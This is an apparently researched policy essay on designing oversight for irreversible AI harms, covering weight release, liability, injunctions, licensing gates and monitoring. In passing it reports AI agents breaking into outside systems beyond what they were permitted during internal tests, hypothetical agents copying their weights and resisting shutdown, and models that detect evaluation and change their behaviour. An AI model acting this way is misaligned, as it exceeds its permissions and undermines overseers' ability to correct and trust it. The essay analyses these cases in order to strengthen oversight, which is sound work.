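# Designing oversight institutions for irreversible AI risks: review bodies, licensing and enforcement

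## What makes an AI harm irreversible, and what an institution must do about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 such models write software, do research tasks and act on the internet for long stretches with little supervision. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States or China. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

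A developer can deploy a finished model in several ways. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, before or without any public release. In a hosted service, the weights stay on machines the company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download. If something goes wrong, the company can repair or switch off a hosted service overnight, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

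Oversight institutions are the people and bodies that check such steps: company safety committees, outside evaluators, regulators, and courts. Much ordinary regulation works by correction. An inspector finds a defect, the manufacturer recalls the product, and a court makes the manufacturer pay the injured. This approach assumes that the risk is correctable, meaning that someone can detect and stop it before the harm becomes irreversible. Some risks from advanced AI may not be correctable.

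### What "irreversible" means

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo, or that can be undone only at a cost or delay that makes the remedy useless. The definition includes the second kind because few harms are irreversible in the strictest sense. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), similarly calls a risk "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it causes lasting changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, or that nobody can ever repair. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) applies the same idea to decisions, defining a decision as irreversible when the expected cost of reversing it is large, whether that cost is physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Under this definition, shutting down critical infrastructure is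 irreversible, even though engineers can eventually switch a power grid back on.

Copying a model's weights is the clearest example of an act that nobody can undo. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models, concludes that nobody can contain these models after release, and that users can modify them to get around the built-in safeguards. Theft has the same effect as publication once the thief passes the file on. The copying does not itself injure anyone, but the developer and the state lose any say over who uses the model. How bad that loss is depends on what the model can do.

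Other changes could be reversed in principle but would be extremely difficult to reverse in practice. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives dependence on AI as one example: as the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on these systems, restraining them becomes harder. The spread of AI chips is another. A government could in theory find and collect chips scattered across many small owners and hidden sites, but it would need a great deal of political support.

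Dependence on an AI system makes mistakes harder to correct, but losing control of the system would remove the ability to correct them, including any that came later. This concern applies mainly to AI agents, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals under only limited or intermittent human oversight. A future agent might acquire its own computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of what governments could try in response. The options include setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and shutting down the global internet, but even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

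### Which losses governments could take back

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Losing that option is not a harm as such, but these cases show where reversal would be difficult.

Barnett rates four pathways as reversible, including the growing political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept international verification. Governments can change their minds about both. Barnett rates six others as "difficult" to reverse, among them society's dependence on AI and the loss of any means to track existing chips, and the remaining five as "almost impossible". These five include continued progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computation every year, and the release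 of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could only help to build, or become, a directly harmful one.

The ratings are one researcher's coarse judgements. Barnett writes that a wide spread of chips "might be effectively irreversible", but he rates that pathway only "difficult" in his table. Still, all five of the "almost impossible" pathways concern methods or software, which people can copy at almost no cost.

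The least obvious entry in that group is developing a dangerous model, even if the company never releases it. The company could delete the model's weights, but it could not prove to anyone else that it had done so. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save numerous intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded the whole process, someone might have read the weights out of the hardware by a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer would find this easier than any outsider. An inspector can watch a company erase a disk, but Barnett calls verifying that no other copy exists an unsolved problem.

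Cryptography offers a partial substitute. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a method for proving that a model has "unlearned" particular data, and then requires every prediction to be linked to the certified new version. The proof establishes which model is in use, but the paper explicitly excludes physical deletion of the old weights, so a copy kept elsewhere and run without proofs would go unnoticed.

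Existing rules share this weakness. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to protecting a model's weights until they either publish them or securely delete them. An outsider can confirm publication in minutes, but largely has to trust the developer's word about deletion. The same commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because there is little left to protect.

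### The time available

For any harm that becomes irreversible at some point, oversight works only if the response is complete before that point. As a plain statement of the requirement:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The clock on both sides starts when the fault or dangerous step begins. This test is arithmetic, not a published theorem, but it is useful for judging any proposed institution. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over decisions nobody can reverse is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain them before the consequences become effectively irreversible.

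Suppose a regulator needs 10 days to detect a problem, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to act, for a total of 16. If a hosted bookkeeping assistant starts introducing errors into its customers' records, and the customers keep backups for 60 days, the regulator orders the service offline on day 16, the customers restore their files, and the harm is a nuisance. If instead a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model and people around the world copy them within six hours, the same regulator acts more than two weeks too late. Even if it worked ten times faster, it would need about 38 hours, and ordering the company to withdraw the model would not remove the copies other people already had.

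A faster response therefore cannot help in the second case. The only remedy is to detect the problem and decide what to do before the release, which starts the clock on the right-hand side.

A company can meet a legal reporting deadline and still report too late for anyone to undo the harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the code requires companies to report irreversible disruption of infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, and serious harm to a person's health within 15. Those periods begin when the company learns of its model's involvement, so they don't include the time before detection. If someone steals a model's weights, a report on day 5 may help the police and help other companies defend themselves, but it is unlikely to get the weights back.

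Routine inspection has a similar limit. An inspector who visits every three months and never misses a fault will still find it, on average, about six weeks after it starts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the tools to intervene in what AI agents do.

The right-hand side can also shrink simply because a system takes more actions, so a very low error rate per action gives little reassurance about a system that acts constantly. Shu and Wei write the chance of at least one irreversible loss in N actions as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any single action causes one. If p is one in a million, a million actions give a 63% chance of a loss. If a fleet of agents takes a million actions a day, the average wait for the first such loss is one day. The formula assumes the actions fail independently. Copies of one model may well share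 faults, in which case failures would cluster and the average would be a poor guide.

### Five things an institution must be able to do

Somebody has to do the work behind each term of the inequality. It divides into five functions:

- See: get information about what a developer is training, using internally and preparing to release. Without it the time to detect has no upper limit.
- Judge: work out whether the information points to a serious danger. This is separate from seeing, as when OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only in July.
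- Permit: hold a step back until the judgement is complete. This is for steps, like the publication of weights, whose effects outrun any possible response.
- Stop: give a binding order to halt training, use or release, or to withdraw a model, and have the means to make it happen.
- Answer for the decision: explain the choice afterwards and bear consequences if it was a bad one.

Answering for the decision does not appear in the inequality, but it affects how long the other functions take. An official who wrongly halts a product hears about it the same day from the company and its customers, but may never hear about letting a dangerous one through if a committee took the decision and nobody recorded who was in favour. Officials who can stop a product will therefore tend to wait for more evidence.

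Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. It depends on technical control, since a regulator's order to withdraw published weights achieves nothing. But technical control is not enough, because a company may have a working off switch for its internal agents and no employee who could use it without asking the executive whose product launch is at stake.

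### Acting before the evidence is in

An institution with these functions has to exist before the harm occurs, when people know least about that harm. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effect on the air. Decades later everyone knew about that effect, but so many other technologies had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

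The UN's scientific panel on AI, in a preliminary report of July 2026 that Dickinson summarises in *AI explained*, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need reliable data before they regulate, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have moved on. Barnett adds that the pathways he studies have no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open.

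Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies and decisions that stay correctable, rather than to rely on better forecasting. On his account, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and quick to repair. These conditions closely match the terms of the inequality. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists some practical ways to keep decisions correctable, such as keeping several technical options alive, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. For AI, the same reasoning favours a hosted service over an open-weight release, at least at first, because the developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back.

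Croy's main objection is that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to give up to keep technologies correctable. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, and any mistakes that do occur may be trivial or rare. Croy thinks that prediction is usually possible to some degree, and that society should always keep some correctable options among those it develops without insisting that every technology be correctable. The objection has force for AI. Open-weight models support research and give many more people access to powerful tools, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, and a rule that kept all weights private would give up those benefits. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises a different worry, that a policy of correcting later may come too late. This is true of published weights, which is a reason to apply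 Collingridge's test before release, while the correctable option is still available.

How far an institution should go to keep AI harms correctable depends partly on how likely the gravest harms are, and scientists disagree about that. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) present as a synthesis of the current evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and cautions that experts' views of their likelihood vary widely. Towards the pessimistic end, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at above ten per cent. No experiment can settle that probability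 in advance. There is much less room for dispute about whether a company can retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a regulator can act on that without first taking a side on human extinction.

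## Theory: when permission beforehand is better than payment afterwards

Croy objected that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much society should pay to keep a technology correctable. Economists had published part of an answer six years before Collingridge's book. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on but never return to wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, nobody yet knows how much people will value keeping the land as it is, but the planner will know more later.

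A planner who waits can still choose to build next year, a choice that building today would end. Waiting therefore has a value beyond whatever the land yields in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. The result holds only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning are all present. If nothing new will be learned, delay has only disadvantages.

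### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. There is a 0.9 chance that the model is safe, in which case the release benefits society by 10. If the model is dangerous, the release causes an irreversible loss of 50. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4

Someone choosing only between releasing the model and shelving it for good would release it, since 4 is more than 0. A third option is a review that always tells safe models from dangerous ones. The delay reduces the benefit of a safe model by 2, to 8, and a dangerous model stays on the company's servers and brings 0.

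review first: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2

The review avoids an expected loss of 5 but causes an expected loss of 1.8 through delay, so waiting is better by 3.2. Economists use "option value" for both the 5 and the 3.2, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Environmental economists mean what learning adds once the decision-maker has chosen to wait, which is 5 here, while investment theorists mean the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 3.2.

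If the company could repair the harm for 5, the answer would change.

release now, repairable harm: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

Releasing now would then be better than reviewing first, even though the model is just as likely to be faulty and the reviewers are just as good. The two options are equally good when the loss is 18. With an irreversible loss of 50, the review is worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 26, or about 4%.

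Reviewers can miss dangerous models or block safe ones. If they miss a share m of the dangerous models, those models are released and cause harm, and waiting is worth 7.2 − 5m. Releasing now is better once m is above 0.64. A review that misses half of all dangerous models is still worth 4.7, slightly more than releasing now. One that misses all of them is worth 2.2, which is 1.8 less than releasing now, because the delay produces no information. If reviewers permanently block a share f of safe models and miss nothing dangerous, waiting is worth 7.2 × (1 − f), and releasing now is better once f is above 0.44.

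As dangerous models become rarer, the share of them that reviewers can miss while still making the review worthwhile falls quickly. If only 5% of models are dangerous, releasing now is worth 7 and a perfect review is worth 7.6, so a review that misses more than 24% of the dangerous models is worse than releasing now.

A company could also learn without a reviewer, by first offering the model as a hosted service and watching what happens. If it could repair any harm in that period for 5, the hosted period would be worth up to 8.5, more than the perfect review. The argument fails for permanent harm that a model can cause even while hosted, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

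### Who should make a company wait

These sums count benefits and losses to everyone. A company that captured the whole benefit and expected to pay for the whole loss would also find that 7.2 is more than 4, and would commission the review without a regulator requiring it. The argument for prior approval therefore depends on whether liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, makes the company pay for the loss.

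Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that determine whether regulation or liability is the better tool: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each tool costs to run.

When developers know more than regulators about which precautions work, that favours liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developers. AI developers hold the training records and test results, and few officials could say which safeguard a given model needs. This advantage is smaller when developers do not understand their own systems. OpenAI engineers, for example, took until July 2026 to understand what they had noticed in May. Governments may also know things that no single company does, such as who is trying to steal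 model weights.

Liability deters a developer less when it might escape a suit. If someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack, victims have little evidence to trace the harm back to the developer. In the worked example, even a company rich enough to pay the full 50 will release now if it thinks the chance of having to pay is below 36%.

Courts spend money mainly when something has gone wrong, while a licensing authority spends it on every application, including the harmless ones. Licensing every small business that builds a product on AI would therefore be far too expensive. Reviewing frontier models would cost much less because only a few companies train them, but the authority would have to compete with those companies for qualified examiners.

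For a bookkeeping assistant that corrupts its customers' records, liability does well on all four conditions. The customers know who sold it to them, the losses are modest, and the seller can usually pay. For the publication of a dangerous model, the likelihood of a lawsuit and the ability to pay both favour regulation, and only the developer's better knowledge clearly favours liability. A regulator would still know less than the developer, so its review would miss a share of dangerous models.

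Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best for society. According to Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI*, regulation typically does not compensate injured people and deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify. Kaminski adds that the light regulation lawmakers have mostly chosen for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. This is a good reason to keep licence holders liable for harm they cause.

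### Companies that cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders, and liability deters a company less if it expects to be in that position. Suppose the company in the example has assets of 10. If its model turns out to be dangerous, it loses those 10, and other people bear the remaining 40 of the harm.

release now, for the company: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

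The company prefers 8 to the 7.2 it would get by waiting, so it releases, and society gets 4. Any company with assets below 18 would make the same choice. It need not be reckless or misinformed to do so, because releasing is in its own interest.

The usual remedy is to require companies to buy insurance, so that an insurer able to pay for the damage has a reason to demand precautions. There may be no such insurer for the worst AI risks. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The filing also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is small compared with the losses at issue here. The warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely,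 because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings. It is better evidence about whether insurers could pay for one, because a company selling shares has no reason to exaggerate the gaps in its insurance.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that nobody could collect damages after a true catastrophe, but thinks courts can charge developers for the risk earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new use for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a disaster, the developer would pay for both the small harm and the disaster it risked. A version Weil presented at Harvard (2026) adds strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was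 careless, and compulsory insurance, with required coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

To deter fully, the award has to equal the expected loss from catastrophe divided by the chance of a near miss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100 each year, the award has to be $100 billion, which the largest companies might survive. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the award has to be $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay. The scheme therefore works only where near misses are much more common than disasters.

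Making developers pay for small harms would probably reduce the risk of some irreversible ones. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into company and government websites during 2026, and that one of OpenAI's systems hacked another AI company on its own in July. These harms are small and have identifiable victims, and they plausibly share causes with a worse loss of control. Large damages for each would give developers a strong reason to fix those causes.

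Other dangers might give no warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it sees a chance to escape human control. The publication or theft of dangerous weights may also lead to serious harm without a smaller accident first. Weil concedes that where near misses are unlikely, the expectation of liability probably won't be a sufficient deterrent, and says it is unclear whether any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

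Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a problem. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate how two kinds of failure are connected inside a system that its own developer may not understand. The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive awards, indicating in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A $100 billion award for a near miss that did $50 million of damage would be 2,000 times the compensation.

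Weil identifies another gap in liability in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. One developer's advance may push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and no court could sensibly hold the first developer liable for what the others then do. He still argues, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that liability should be the main tool, against critics who see it as a stopgap until regulation arrives. He has a strong case that punitive damages would improve on present law for harms preceded by warning signs, but given his own concessions, the argument for prior approval still holds for harms that are sudden and permanent.

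### Asking a court to act first

Courts can act before an injury occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked for one against the leading AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the San Francisco court to bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

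The nonprofits rely on a California statute against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the public's health and comfort. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Swenson reports that the groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work, which matters because the statute lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property themselves.

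An injunction avoids the problem of companies that cannot pay, because it prevents the harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. But the plaintiffs are effectively asking a judge to do a licensing authority's work with a law that legislators wrote for other purposes. The judge has no technical staff and would have to decide how likely a future catastrophe is from the filings of opposing lawyers. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so a new developer, or one in China, could go ahead.

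Lawsuits can also be slow, as an earlier case suggests. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The parties were still arguing over which court should hear the case in September, when a federal judge returned it to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction against new OpenAI models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). By mid-November the judge had not ruled. By then, after Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though this does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. The spokesperson also said that policy should cover the entire industry and "not just one company", which is a fair objection to regulating by lawsuit.

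Other plaintiffs want the opposite outcome. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports a suit by AI users in two states, who argue that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow their work. In principle, a developer could face one court order to stop its work and another not to coordinate a pause with its rivals.

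The San Francisco suit could also make companies less open. The plaintiffs build much of their case from the defendants' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance and its chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If such statements became grounds for a shutdown, lawyers would advise executives to make fewer of them, and regulators would lose some of the little information they now have. No court had ruled on the suit by the day after its filing.

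### Sorting harms by legal tool

Judges and legislators would find all this easier with a rule for which harms need prevention and which can wait for a lawsuit. *Beyond Remediation*, a recent preprint, proposes one under the name "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline". It assigns each kind of harm to a legal tool:

- Harms that people can repair go to ordinary remedies, such as corrections and penalties.
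- Local but irreversible harms, such as a ruined reputation, fall under strict liability.
- Irreversible harms that spread through a whole social system call for safeguards in the product's design before use.
- Job losses from AI that works as intended go to economic policy, since there is no defect to fix.

A harm is systemic only if it cannot be undone, alters trust or the standing of institutions across many settings, and spreads faster than any central body can correct it. The leading example is misinformation that people still believe after a correction.

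The preprint's basic idea agrees with the worked example, where the need for review depends on the cost of undoing the harm. But the baseline does not fit the most serious AI risks well. Published weights that help someone make a pathogen spread quickly and cannot be recalled, but the harm is to people's bodies, and it is unclear whether that would meet the condition about trust and institutions. The tests also leave out whether the company could pay for the harm, although inability to pay is one of Shavell's main reasons for regulating. The preprint's recommended safeguards, such as labels showing where content came from and interfaces that slow users down, would do nothing about a stolen model.

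The baseline is also hard to apply in practice, because it classifies harms, whereas an official has to classify a proposed step before anyone knows what harm will follow. The preprint draws on a comparison of existing AI rules and on earlier research, but not on a trial in which officials sort real cases. Without such a trial, it is hard to say whether two regulators would put the same product in the same category.

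### When caution is the irreversible step

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the idea that caution is the safe default, argues that regulation creates risks too, and that some of these are as permanent as the harms it prevents. For example, patients could die while a review delays a model that would have helped to find a treatment. An agency with the power to decide who may build advanced AI may also be difficult to abolish, and a government could use that power against its opponents. Economic analysis can include these risks since, as the OECD notes, a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits.

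To include the objection in the example, let d be the loss from delay if the model is safe, and let K be the lasting loss from creating the power to withhold permission.

review first: 0.9 × (10 − d) − K

In the original case, d = 2 and K = 0. If there is still no lasting cost, releasing now becomes better than review once delay uses up more than about 5.6 of the 10. If d stays at 2, releasing now becomes better once K is above 3.2. Smaller increases in d and K can have the same effect together. If d is 4 and K is 1.5, the review is worth 3.9, slightly less than releasing now, although neither increase alone would have changed the answer.

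The objection therefore removes any automatic preference for waiting, but it does not create one for release, because an institution's designers can limit d and K, while nobody can limit the spread of published weights. A deadline for the reviewers limits d, and a law that expires unless legislators renew it limits K, at least in theory. Sunstein's point is strongest against an open-ended freeze like the one the San Francisco plaintiffs want, and much weaker against a review of a few weeks.

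Urgent need also weakens the case for waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule in favour of keeping options open holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. During a deadly epidemic, a country might reasonably release a useful model that it would otherwise hold back.

The loss from delay also determines how likely danger must be before a review is justified. With d at 2 and no lasting loss, a 4% chance that the model is dangerous is enough. If a slower review raises d to 5, the chance has to be above 9%. A faster regulator can therefore justify reviewing some models that a slower one should allow without review.

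## Proposed designs for licensing and review bodies

Licensing, or prior approval, prohibits an activity until an authority permits it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for applying it to frontier models. They suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy such a model widely, and possibly another to develop it. They wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate, and worried that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

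Two proposals together outline a licensing procedure that runs from notice of a training run to withdrawal of the licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. Developers would need a federal agency's approval at each stage of a model's development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a slower path, in which a duty to notify the government gradually becomes a duty to get its permission.

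### From notice to permission to train

*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer first tell the regulator that it is planning a large training run and how much computation the run will use. They also start discussing which features might be hard to prove safe. No model exists yet, so there is nothing to undo. The developer has to prove very little at this stage, and most projects are small enough to leave the process here.

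Permission to train is the last check before a step that may be irreversible because, as Barnett argued, nobody can prove that every copy of a dangerous model's weights is gone. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer. Belfield proposes that the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. The case would cover the model's expected capabilities, the plans for testing it and the protection of its weights. The training run would go ahead only if regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough.

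*Certified Safe* also asks the developer to forecast how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A developer that forecasts too high has to pay for security it does not need, while one that forecasts too low risks a forced pause. The developer then tests intermediate versions of the model against the forecast. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later estimates and perhaps tighten security. If the model already matches the best models in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the regulator can halt the run.

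A pause prevents further training but cannot recover an intermediate version that someone has already stolen, so both proposals set security conditions before training starts. Belfield uses RAND's five-level scale and notes that in 2024 no company had reached level three, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

### Permission for internal use and for release

A licence required only for public release would not have covered the best-known AI incident of 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents whose traffic puzzled engineers in May broke into parts of another company's systems while running in internal training and cybersecurity tests. Anderljung and colleagues had already pointed out that companies use models internally before releasing them, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

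*Certified Safe* treats internal use as one of several settings, each with its own requirements. A model that only trusted employees can use might need less testing for social bias, for example. At this stage the company can still switch the model off and keep its weights private, but it cannot undo what an agent has done to outside systems. The most useful evidence would therefore show whether the company can see what the model is doing, limit what it can reach, and stop it.

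This gate would be hard to enforce because a company could secretly copy a finished model and let its engineers use it. *Certified Safe* counts such hidden use among the most serious obstacles to licensing, and its main remedy is legal protection for whistleblowers. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators first got an explanation from an employee who defied instructions.

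Before release, the developer must show that the model meets requirements agreed with the regulator during training. The developer runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. Few requirements for AI could be as precise as the aircraft rule that emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, so the developer would often have to argue from several pieces of evidence. To show that a hosted model will not help anyone make a pathogen, it might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge even with its safeguards removed, or that filters catch the dangerous requests, and support each claim with separate tests.

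If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a license listing the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. Nobody can recall published weights, so a well-designed scheme would require separate permission for an open-weight release, preferably after a period of hosted use.

### Whether anyone can show that a model is safe

The most damaging objection to this sequence is that nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence that the release gate requires. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this, rating both writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" problems, meaning that licensing will fail without much more research.

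Drug regulators can choose their error rate in advance. *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds each study to a 5% error rate, so that it wrongly approves at most five of every hundred ineffective drugs studied. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), doubt that this approach would work for AI. In passages that *Certified Safe* quotes, they argue that approval regulation was built for a world of "large samples and well-defined risks", which does not describe AI. They also warn that regulators may set standards on the false assumption that no future harm will be much worse than past ones.

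Even a well-defined risk takes a lot of testing when it is rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million independent tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the model has to behave in them as it would in deployment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Full access to the weights does not solve this.

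Supporters of licensing reply that a safety case need not prove that a model is well behaved if it can show that the model is too weak to do serious harm, or that the company could contain it. They add that the regulator could ask developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, without putting a number on what remains. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that a demanding regulator gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would.

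These replies work better for some permissions than for others. If the evidence is inconclusive, a regulator can allow a limited hosted service, watch it closely and withdraw it if necessary. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so weak evidence is a reason to refuse permission to publish them. As models become more capable, developers will also less often be able to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They will then have to rely on evidence about safeguards and control, which is harder to obtain.

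### Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal

*Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator keep testing the model with the newest methods after release. The developer also reports accidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its permission, but the burden of proof has now moved to the regulator, which has to find something wrong before it can act.

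An expiry date would move the burden back to the developer, which would have to make its case again or stop. *Certified Safe* rejects regular renewal because the frontier moves quickly. This is reasonable if a company retires each model within a year, but less so if hospitals and banks build services on a model and keep it running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a way to enforce expiry, in which cryptographic licences built into AI chips would act as a remote off-switch if nobody renewed them. The technique still needs research.

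Designers also have to decide whether an application succeeds or fails when the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval will let through some dangerous models when the agency is overworked, and automatic refusal will block safe ones. Automatic approval is tolerable for a small hosted trial that the company can end the next day, but the default for publishing weights should be refusal.

### Changes agreed in advance

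Companies often update models after release, and a full review of every update would delay both improvements and safety fixes. US medical-device law partly addresses this problem by letting the maker of a device that uses machine learning include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. Significant changes outside the plan still need one.

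A licence for a frontier model could allow retraining that makes the model refuse more harmful requests, provided that its scores on agreed tests of dangerous capabilities rise by no more than 3%. Giving the model new tools, letting it work unsupervised for longer or publishing its weights would need a new review. The increase should be measured from the version the regulator approved, because ten successive updates that each raise a score by 2% would raise it by 22% in total.

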